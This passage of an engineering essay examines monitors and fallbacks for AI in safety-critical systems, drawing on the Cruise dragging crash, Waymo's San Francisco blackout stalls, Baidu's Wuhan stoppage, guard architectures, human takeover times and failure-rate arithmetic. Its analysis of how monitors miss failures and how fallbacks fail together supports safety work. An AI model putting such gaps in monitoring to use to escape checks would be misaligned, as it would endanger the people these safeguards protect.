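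The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would have detected nothing. A much simpler check, which detected that the wheels were slipping but did not recognise a person, stopped a manoeuvre that could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. American drivers have a fatal accident roughly once every 100 million miles. These figures measure different harms, but they suggest that a fallback used only after collisions can account for a large part of a vehicle's acceptable risk. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still after this crash.

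Koopman thinks the car should not have moved until it had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, and he recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. The designers may have been reluctant to make cars wait because Cruise had been heavily criticized for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. If so, they reduced one danger of stopping but created a worse one by having the car move.

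### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The requests had worked well in smaller power failures.

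This time there were too many requests. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and that some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. The company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

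Some of the delays were too long for the fire and ambulance services. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report by the county transport agency (SFCTA), describes how Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars. The agency also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

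The cars could handle dark traffic lights in general. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The bottleneck was the remote staff, and a simple model shows why a procedure that suits a small fleet can fail in a larger one. Suppose there are N cars, each drives for d minutes between requests, and the staff can answer c requests a minute. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average wait is about

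N/c − d

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so these numbers are invented. If the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and each car drives for ten minutes between requests, a fleet of 300 cars sends at most 30 requests a minute, and the cars hardly wait. With 800 of the same cars running the same software, the average wait is ten minutes, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

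Real conditions can be worse than this model. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. He adds that if the power failure had taken down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any remote help. That would have been a common-cause failure, in which the event that triggers the fallback also disables something the fallback depends on.

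Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that cars there need to ask less often. At a public hearing in March 2026, it apologised for the disruption and agreed with city officials that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move their cars.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure". The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Passengers could open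 the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries.

The cause is less clear than in San Francisco. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service had blamed network problems, while Baidu had given no official explanation. If the network was responsible, all the cars depended on one connection, and losing it triggered the same fallback in every car at once. Nothing in these reports suggests that the roads were impassable or the cars had broken down mechanically. By Smith's standard, the cars may have reached the attainable condition but not the expected one.

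### Safe for one car, unsafe for a hundred

The stopped cars in San Francisco and Wuhan show that whether a state is safe also depends on where the machine is and how many others are in the same state, though engineers often speak of safety as a property of the machine alone. One taxi stopped at a quiet junction is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped on main roads can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient, even if each car has its hazard lights on and is behaving as its designers intended.

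Germany's electricity grid had the same problem. Grid rules once required small solar installations to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, which was sensible when there were few of them. After solar power had spread, so many installations would have switched off at once that the sudden loss of power could have destabilised the grid. The rules had to change, even though each installation was working as specified.

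A safety analysis of one vehicle can miss this kind of danger because it treats the surroundings as fixed. For a fleet, engineers also have to ask which events could trigger many fallbacks at once, and whether the roads, remote staff and recovery crews could handle them. A company using the same software could meet the fallback condition with 100 cars but fail to meet it with 1,000.

### Better fallbacks or none

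These cases suggest that designers chose the wrong fallback or planned for too few cars, and Cruise and Waymo both responded by changing their fallbacks. None of them is a good argument for having no fallback. Without one, a car that could not interpret a dark junction would have to drive through it anyway, and a car that had just hit somebody would continue its journey.

The improvements can conflict, however. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation after the crash could have avoided the dragging entirely. During the San Francisco power failure, cars waiting for remote confirmation blocked the streets. Both lessons can be right, because the situations differ in how often they occur and how many cars they affect. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and usually involve one car, so waiting causes little disruption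 and may prevent a terrible injury. A power failure affects hundreds of cars at once, and most of them can cross the junction safely without help.

A good fallback therefore has to suit the situation, which makes it harder to keep simple. Planning ahead can help. A car could enter a junction only when there is room to leave it, much as the simulated drone crossed the road only when it could land on one side or the other. Operators could limit the number of cars in an area to what their remote staff can handle. But some choices still have to be made at the moment of failure. A car that has lost its cameras can stop in its lane using only its brakes. To reach the shoulder, it has to detect whether another vehicle or a person is in the way, which may require the kind of perception that has just failed.

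## Whether the fallback must be free of AI

A car that has lost its main cameras may need a second neural network to reach the shoulder. The limp-home argument rules this out, because engineers couldn't justify confidence in the second network any more than in the first. Whether the ban makes sense depends on what "AI-free" means and whether an AI-free fallback exists for the task.

### What counts as AI-free

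A braking program that engineers wrote by hand still depends on AI if it gets the positions of other road users from a neural network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the program will not brake for her. The Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over went wrong in much this way. The fallback therefore includes everything it needs while in control, not just the code that gives the commands.

A small network that backs up a large one is a harder case. Suppose its developers have frozen it, meaning they have stopped training it and its behaviour no longer changes. It is still AI, so a literal ban on AI fallbacks would exclude it. But engineers can prove some properties of small networks, which weakens the reason for the ban. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out one reason these proofs do not scale to large networks, which is that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete.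 In the worst case, every known method takes impractically long for a large network.

A learning process can also produce an ordinary table. A program might spend weeks working out the best action for every combination of speed and distance, and the finished system would only look up the answer. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, stores a similar table, though its developers computed it from a model of how aircraft move rather than from training examples. For the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained a set of small neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the memory from over 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks and found a counterexample to another. A literal ban on AI in the fallback would allow the table and reject the networks, although both give nearly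 the same advice and engineers can check both by computer.

Software written by an AI can also run without any AI. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. But a proof covers only the stated property. The proof for one library shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size, and a braking program with a proof like this could still brake too late.

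These cases suggest defining "AI-free" by how engineers justify the fallback, not by who or what produced it. A fallback would count as AI-free if engineers can state what it must do and verify that it does so without relying on how well training data represent the world. Everything the fallback depends on while it is in control must meet the same standard, so the hand-written braking program does not qualify if it depends on learned perception. A verified table qualifies, as does AI-written code once somebody has proved that it has the required property. A small network qualifies only for the properties that somebody has proved.

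### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if guards that use no AI, for either perception or action, can check and enforce its safety. They call it "unassuredly guarded" if the guards depend on AI, usually because they need it for perception.

They divide an AI driver into two parts. The perception part builds a world model, which records where the road and the other road users are. The action part uses this model to decide what to do. Bloomfield and Rushby then compare eight designs, which differ in what engineers add to these two parts:

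| What engineers add to the AI driver | Can they assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A conventional guard that checks actions against the AI's own world model | No |
| An action guard with a separate world model, also built by AI | No |
| Two different AI perception systems that build one shared model, and an action guard | Weakly |
| A conventional backup guard | Yes |
| A conventional backup guard and an action guard | Yes |
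| A conventional backup guard, an action guard and two AI perception systems | Yes |
| The same, with several backup guards for different driving conditions | Yes |

Even a fully verified action guard can approve a fatal manoeuvre if the AI has left a pedestrian out of the world model. Giving the guard its own AI-built model does not solve this, because the guard's model could be the wrong one.

Combining two perception systems into one model is somewhat better, since they may make different mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a model that predicts what the sensors should report next, so that a wrong prediction serves as a warning. For example, if a vehicle the car is following suddenly disappears from view, the system can treat it as hidden behind another vehicle and drive more cautiously. But they also note that a system unable to detect white trucks against clouds will predict that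 no truck is there, and its sensors will seem to confirm this until the car hits one.

All four assured designs have a conventional backup guard. The AI layers above it make the ride more pleasant by reducing how often the backup has to act. If the AI driver detected a cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the backup would detect only an unknown obstruction and brake hard. A safety layer with its own AI perception could change lanes before that became necessary.

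A "yes" in the table assumes that the backup can detect every hazard and respond safely. This is plausible for a drone inside a geofence. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the backup's coverage and the acceptability of its interventions need careful justification. Most of the disagreement about AI-free fallbacks is about whether anyone can provide that justification.

### The perception problem

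The obvious backup for a car is automatic emergency braking. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how quickly the gap is closing, and a simple program brakes if a collision is near. Engineers can assure such a system. (Many production cars now also use cameras with learned image recognition for this purpose, so emergency braking is AI-free only in its simpler forms.)

But collisions with something straight ahead are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. In American Automobile Association tests they also cite, existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A robotaxi can also do harm without hitting anything, for example by blocking a fire engine, and a collision detector would not detect this.

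Accidents vary, but in the last second before a collision a car can do little except brake or swerve. A few simple guards might therefore be enough to carry out the response, but they also have to detect the danger. Waiting until the last second will often be too late, and acting earlier requires predicting what other road users will do, which makes the simple methods less accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between guards that engineers can assure but that may intervene too crudely, and guards that behave acceptably but use AI that nobody can assure.

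### Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

Bansal and colleagues try to escape this choice by giving the guard an easier task. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the Uber crash, and in each case the software had failed to register or had disregarded something in the car's path. To avoid hitting an object, the car does not need to know what it is. If O₁, O₂, …, Oₘ are the areas that m obstacles occupy, the car is safe as long as it stays out of their union:

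O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₘ

The union is the same whether O₁ is a bicycle or a bin. It's also the same if the guard mistakes two neighbouring objects for one.

Their guard finds obstacles with an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out beams at several angles, one above another, and each beam returns a point where it hits something. The algorithm starts from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and calculates the slope to the next point up:

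α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height between the points and Δx is the horizontal distance. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the beam as having hit an obstacle. For two points a metre apart on a flat road, a rise of 5 centimetres gives a slope of 3 degrees, which counts as road. A rise of 30 centimetres gives 17 degrees, which counts as an obstacle.

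Because the rule is so simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. If a regulator decides how small an obstacle a car must avoid, engineers can calculate how far away the guard will detect it, and from this the highest speed at which the car can still stop. With the lidar in their simulation, that speed was 64 km/h for a parked saloon car. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but detection of the saloon was guaranteed only within 21 metres, partly because the gaps between the lidar's beams widen with distance. A lidar with more closely spaced beams allows higher speeds.

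They tested the algorithm on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather drives by Waymo cars. The data contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting an object once for each frame it appeared in. An automatic comparison showed that the algorithm had detected 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected these too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

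They also simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle and deleted that vehicle from the AI's output. At speeds below the calculated limit, the results were the same as if the car had braked from the start of the test, which is the best any guard could achieve. Above the limit, there were more collisions.

This is good evidence that a guard without learning can detect large, solid objects in clear weather, but weaker evidence that it would work on ordinary roads. The proof covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and it doesn't limit false alarms, which Jackson and colleagues considered the main difficulty. It also assumes clean air. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated car would have to stay below about 44 km/h in haze. The method could not work at all in dense fog,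 because the lidar would reach only 1 metre and its nearest beam meets the road 3.9 metres away.

In his lecture slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby makes the same case for simpler perception. He notes that a lane-keeping system has to find the lane, whereas its monitor only has to check that nothing is in the way or coming towards the car. He thinks such monitors would "surely" have prevented the Uber crash and two fatal Tesla crashes.

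This is too confident for the Uber crash. By the time the software first placed Elaine Herzberg partly in the car's path, it was too late to stop. A monitor that reacted only to objects already in the way would have slowed the car before it hit her, which might have saved her life. To prevent the collision, it would have had to account for where she could be a few seconds later. Bansal and colleagues' guard does this by allowing for an obstacle to accelerate in any direction, up to some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more often the car will brake for people only standing at the kerb. Rushby himself warns that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance.

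### Where AI was needed in the first place

Adelard's more general objection, in its report to the nuclear regulator, is that developers would not have used AI if a conventional program could do the job. It therefore considers a conventional backup unlikely in most cases and expects the AI to hand over to a person. It adds that some AI systems behave in such complex ways that only another AI could monitor them, though the monitor might be simpler or easier to explain.

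Adelard's objection applies to a backup that has to do the same job as the system it replaces. It has less force against a backup with a simpler job, such as a lidar guard that only has to stop a car or a controller that only has to close a valve. The objection is strongest where no simple action makes the system safe. For example, if a network that reads medical scans stops working, no simple program can finish the diagnosis, and the only safe action is to wait for a doctor.

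Engineers can also make the backup's job easier by dividing up the conditions in which it works. Bloomfield and Rushby call these small parts of the operational design domain "micro-ODDs". In dense traffic, the backup could use forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it could look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without AI, and slow down gently. A separate detector would choose the right backup. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that engineers have some reason to trust. However, engineers would have to verify each extra backup, and choosing the wrong one would be a new hazard.

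Layers can make a crude backup tolerable. Suppose an AI driver makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres, and a learned safety layer corrects 99 percent of these mistakes smoothly. The backup then has to brake hard for the AI driver's mistakes only once every 100,000 kilometres. But if the backup also brakes for a plastic bag every 500 kilometres, correcting the AI driver's mistakes will not prevent these false alarms. The safety layer can prevent them only if it recognises in advance what will set off the backup, as in the example of the cardboard box.

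### Production cars with two driving systems

Carmakers and their suppliers have started selling designs that pair two driving systems. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA does most of the driving with an "end-to-end" AI system, a single learned system that takes in camera images and plans the car's path. A second, "classical" system runs in parallel and adds redundancy and safety limits. NVIDIA describes the same pairing for the new Mercedes S-Class, whose design it calls ready for level 4.

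This resembles the Simplex architecture, but a "classical" system can still contain AI. In the car industry, the word usually means that engineers have split driving into separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, often with hand-written rules for planning. The perception stage normally uses neural networks. If both of a car's driving systems rely on learned perception, the second can protect against a bad decision by the first, but both may fail to detect the same pedestrian.

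Something also has to choose between the two systems. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software. If the evaluator makes this choice, it is the monitor in the limp-home argument, and a verified second system would be of little use unless the evaluator was trustworthy.

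The Israeli supplier Mobileye uses three systems. A majority vote does not work for many driving decisions, because the systems may give three different answers, such as turning left, turning right and going straight on. Mobileye therefore gives each system a different role. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the Fallback supplies an alternative. If the Primary's path passes the Guardian's check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the Fallback's path.

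In an investor presentation, Mobileye states that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination's error is of the order of ε². The final answer can be wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail, and the probability of that is at most about 3ε². If each system failed independently once in 1,000 decisions, the combination would fail about three times in a million.

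Nothing in this rule requires the Fallback to be free of AI, and Mobileye's probably isn't. Mobileye says it divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, and uses one or more dedicated AI models for each. It combines these with hand-written formulas, including rules for keeping a safe distance, but the formulas rely on sensing to locate other vehicles. Unless some part of the design can detect obstacles without machine learning, it depends mainly, in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, on diversity between learned systems, which gives weak assurance.

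The companies may still be right to build cars this way. A second learned system can catch many of the first one's mistakes, and it can drive to the shoulder, which a radar and a brake alone cannot do. These designs show that developers who want a capable fallback tend to put learning into it, but not that such a fallback is safe enough, because none of these descriptions includes how often the two systems fail together.

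### Handing over to a person

The most common fallback without AI is a person. People can recognise a pedestrian, understand a police officer's hand signals and improvise, which seems to solve the perception problem, but they need time to take over and must then be good enough at the task.

Researchers have used driving simulators to measure how quickly people take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. Many of these studies used urgent situations, in which people react faster. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took over without time pressure at 70 miles an hour. The median was 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road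 and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have travelled about 800 metres.

Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety argument, since the slow drivers are the ones who crash. If a design allows ten seconds for a handover, engineers need to know how many drivers take longer than that, including drivers who are asleep or ill. Drivers also don't drive well as soon as they take the controls. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. A human fallback may therefore work if the system can predict a problem a minute ahead, such as the end of the motorway section on which it can operate. It's a poor fallback for a failure that leaves two seconds, or the 0.2 seconds that the operator of the Uber car had.

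A human fallback also has to be free of AI in the sense defined above. If an AI system filters the alarms and summarises the readings in a control room, an operator who takes over may still be relying on the component that has failed. Adelard warns that operators may trust such information too much, and that important omissions are harder to spot than incorrect information. Operators need access to the original instruments and have to know how to read them.

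Some tasks have no human fallback because they would need too many people. Adelard lists the ability to do such tasks among the main benefits of AI. If a company runs 10,000 driverless cars because it could not hire 10,000 drivers, it cannot hand them all over to drivers when the software fails. A mild version of this problem occurred during the San Francisco power failure, when the cars needed only an occasional answer from a person and still waited too long.

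### Air France 447 and "never give up"

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot detected that the readings no longer agreed and disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that there is little room at that height between flying too slowly and too fast. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew did not recover, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

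The autopilot contained no machine learning, but the accident is an important test of the limp-home argument. Taken literally, both conditions were met, since the system detected its failure immediately and the crew took over without AI. The fallback failed because the crew faced a difficult problem without preparation and did not follow the required procedure.

Rushby objects that the automation in such designs "gives up when things get difficult" and leaves the pilot with the problem. Human pilots follow a structured handover, in which one says "your airplane" and the other says "my airplane", and he thinks automation should do at least this much. In an aircraft with only one pilot, it might have to do more. Alves and colleagues, who include Rushby, note that this pilot could be busy fighting a cockpit fire. They conclude that the automation must "never give up", even in conditions for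 which nobody could certify it.

Alves and colleagues point out that safety assessments of current aircraft largely assume that disconnecting the automation is safe. Air France 447 casts doubt on this assumption, but it does not show that the fallback should have used AI. When airspeed data are missing, the recommended procedure is to keep the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust constant. An ordinary program could do that without the startle that can affect a pilot. Alves and colleagues add that nobody could certify this as safe either, because there is no truly safe way to fly without airspeed data. Holding pitch and thrust constant would probably still have been better than what happened.

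Their second example is more favourable to AI. In 1989, United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulic systems and therefore its normal flight controls. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Alves and colleagues suggest that an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself to how the damaged aircraft responds, could do the same. Engineers could not certify such a controller because they cannot test it on every kind of damage. But banning uncertified automation would not make anyone safer if the aircraft would otherwise have no controls.

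This suggests a limit on the fifth premise. The safety case should not depend on a fallback that nobody can verify, but a system can have an unverified last resort for when no verified option remains. Alves and colleagues propose lower certification requirements for such a mode. They would treat an aircraft in it like one whose pilot has declared an emergency, so that it lands as soon as possible. They warn that manufacturers could use the mode to avoid certifying difficult situations they ought to have prepared for, and that the system could enter it when nothing is seriously wrong. They think runtime monitoring could prevent unnecessary activation, but the last resort would then depend on a trustworthy monitor.

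### Loss of skill

People can also become worse at a task because AI normally does it or helps them do it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four hospitals in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent for the patients they still examined without AI.

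After the hospitals bought the AI, doctors working without it detected about a fifth fewer adenomas than before. If lost skill caused this, the doctors have become a worse fallback. The study compared different patients before and after, and did not assign them at random, so part of the fall may have another cause. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. New doctors who have always worked with AI might never acquire the skill.

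A fallback that was good enough when regulators approved a system may therefore not be good enough a few years later, even if the machine hasn't changed. Companies also have a financial incentive to get rid of their fallback. Adelard says that operators of nuclear AI applications need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves or with conventional tools, but it also notes that companies may introduce AI in order to employ less skilled and cheaper staff.

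The usual remedy is regular practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, worried about pilots' manual skills, encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Practice with handovers also helps. In the 129 driving studies, people who had already experienced a takeover in the experiment responded faster to the next one.

Practice has a cost if the AI is better than the person, since somebody gets the worse service while the person practises. Suppose doctors find adenomas in a share a of patients with AI, h without AI if they stay in practice, and d without AI if they don't. If they practise on a share p of patients, and the AI is unavailable for a share q, practice finds more adenomas overall when

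p(a − h) < q(h − d)

If a is 30 percent, h is 28 percent and d is 22 percent (all invented values), practice is worthwhile when p is less than three times q. If the AI is unavailable for 1 percent of patients, doctors could practise on up to 3 percent. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to maintain their skill. If it isn't, simulators or recorded examinations are better, because they put no patient at a disadvantage.

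Practice without automation is easier to justify where a failure can kill hundreds of people. A few hours of slightly less smooth flying matter much less than a crew that cannot handle the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects. The same reasoning applies to a chemical plant, where managers can switch off the AI during a planned drill and measure how long the operators take to bring the process under stable control. If the safety case is based on the operators needing 30 minutes and they take two hours, the plant does not meet the fallback condition, regardless of the procedures in its emergency manual.

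## What detection and fallback gain in numbers

A monitor and a fallback are worth having if they lower the rate at which a system does harm. Five quantities are enough for a rough calculation:

- λ, the learned component's hazardous failures per hour
- c, the monitor's detection coverage
- q, the probability that the fallback fails when it is needed
- φ, the number of false alarms per hour
- r, the probability that a needless fallback causes harm

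The rate of harm is then about

λ(1 − c) + λcq + φr

These terms stand for failures the monitor misses, failures it catches but the fallback cannot correct, and false alarms that cause an accident, such as when a car brakes unnecessarily and a lorry hits it from behind. The sum counts every uncorrected failure as harmful and assumes that failures and alarms are too rare to overlap.

### A worked example

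Suppose a component fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours and its monitor catches 99 percent of these failures. The fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. A false alarm occurs every 100 hours, and one needless fallback in 100,000 causes harm. These values are illustrative. The 99 percent catch rate is optimistic, since the three runway monitors described earlier caught only about half of the errors. The fallback's failure rate is more realistic. *SIL Calculations* (The 61508 Association, 2024) puts one failure per 1,000 demands at the strict end of SIL 2 for functions that act only when called on.

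| Source of harm | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failed fallbacks | 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| False alarms | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Without detection and a fallback, the component would cause harm once in 10,000 hours. With them, it would cause harm about once in 830,000 hours, mostly because some failures go undetected. This rate is within the SIL 1 range, so it might be good enough for traffic lights, but it is about 1,200 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

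In the earlier calculation, a target of 10⁻⁹ required coverage of at least 99.999 percent, but at that minimum, missed failures alone use up the whole allowance. If the three sources of harm share the allowance equally, the monitor can miss at most one failure in 300,000, and the fallback can fail at most once in 300,000 uses.

Changing one value at a time shows which improvements matter:

| Change to the example | Harm per hour | Main source |
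|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Missed failures |
| Coverage of 99.9% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | All three equally |
| Coverage of 99.999% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Failed fallbacks and false alarms |
| Fallback fails once in 10 uses | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Failed fallbacks |
| One false alarm per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | False alarms |
| Component fails once in a million hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | False alarms |

In the last row, the component is 100 times better but the system is only about 11 times safer, because the false alarms continue as before. Protection can even make a very good component more dangerous. It reduces harm only if

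λc(1 − q) > φr

If the example's other values stay the same, a component that fails less than about once in 10 million hours would be safer without its monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures a monitor's safety gain on a scale from −1 to 1, so a monitor that reduces safety can receive a negative score.

The same comparison can help engineers decide whether to add another monitor. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, adding a monitor of the network's internal state to the other two caught errors on another 2.3 percent of the images but also rejected correct results on another 3.6 percent. The addition reduces harm only if a needless rejection is less than about two-thirds as harmful as an error that gets through.

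### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation uses the same q whether or not the learned component has just failed. This is too optimistic if a single cause can disable both the component and its fallback.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a fire at an oil and gas facility during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered all of them. Workers had recently overhauled it, and some air had probably remained in the lines.

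Engineers often model shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner. If each of two similar channels fails with probability p when needed, the probability that both fail is about

((1 − β)p)² + βp

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands (p = 10⁻³) and the channels share no causes of failure, both fail together once in a million demands. If 10 percent of each channel's failures come from shared causes (β = 10 percent), both fail together about once in 10,000. However reliable the channels are, adding the second reduces failures by at most a factor of about 1/β, which is 10 in this case.

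In the 61508 Association's worked example, a system protects a pipe from excessive pressure by closing either of two valves. The example's formulas and failure data give one valve a 0.95 percent chance of failing when needed. If the valves failed independently, the chance of neither closing would be 0.012 percent. With a β of 10 percent, it is 0.105 percent, and about nine-tenths of that comes from shared causes.

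A checklist in IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5 and 10 percent. Hauge and colleagues checked such assumptions against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. The number of common-cause failures varied greatly between installations, so these averages may not fit a particular plant. But the averages suggest engineers have been too optimistic about redundant equipment.

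For a learned component and its fallback, β can stand for the share of the component's hazardous failures whose cause also disables the fallback. The term for failed fallbacks then changes from λcq to

λc[β + (1 − β)q]

In the worked example, a β of 10 percent raises the total rate of harm ninefold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even with a β of 0.5 percent, shared causes alone would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the aviation limit.

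These percentages come from similar pieces of hardware. A neural network has less in common with a radar and a simple braking program than one valve has with another, so β for a network and that kind of fallback could be much lower. It could also be close to 100 percent for some failures, as when the Cruise taxi's fallback relied on the perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

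### Programs that fail together

Identical copies of a program contain the same faults, so a second copy does not protect against them. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite experience with digital control in nuclear plants, where such shared software faults are the main common-cause concern. The established defence is to use different designs, which works well only if separately written programs fail independently.

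Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

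Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computer rounding can make the cosine comparison wrong in borderline cases. The shared faults also occurred across the two universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

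Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions of a program may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless. They also warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined different agents, models and programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

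Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. This is a useful improvement, but their figures imply that independent programs would have averaged less than one failure per group.

Majority voting also had a limited benefit in a larger comparison, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which used twelve language models to solve 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all the programs. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

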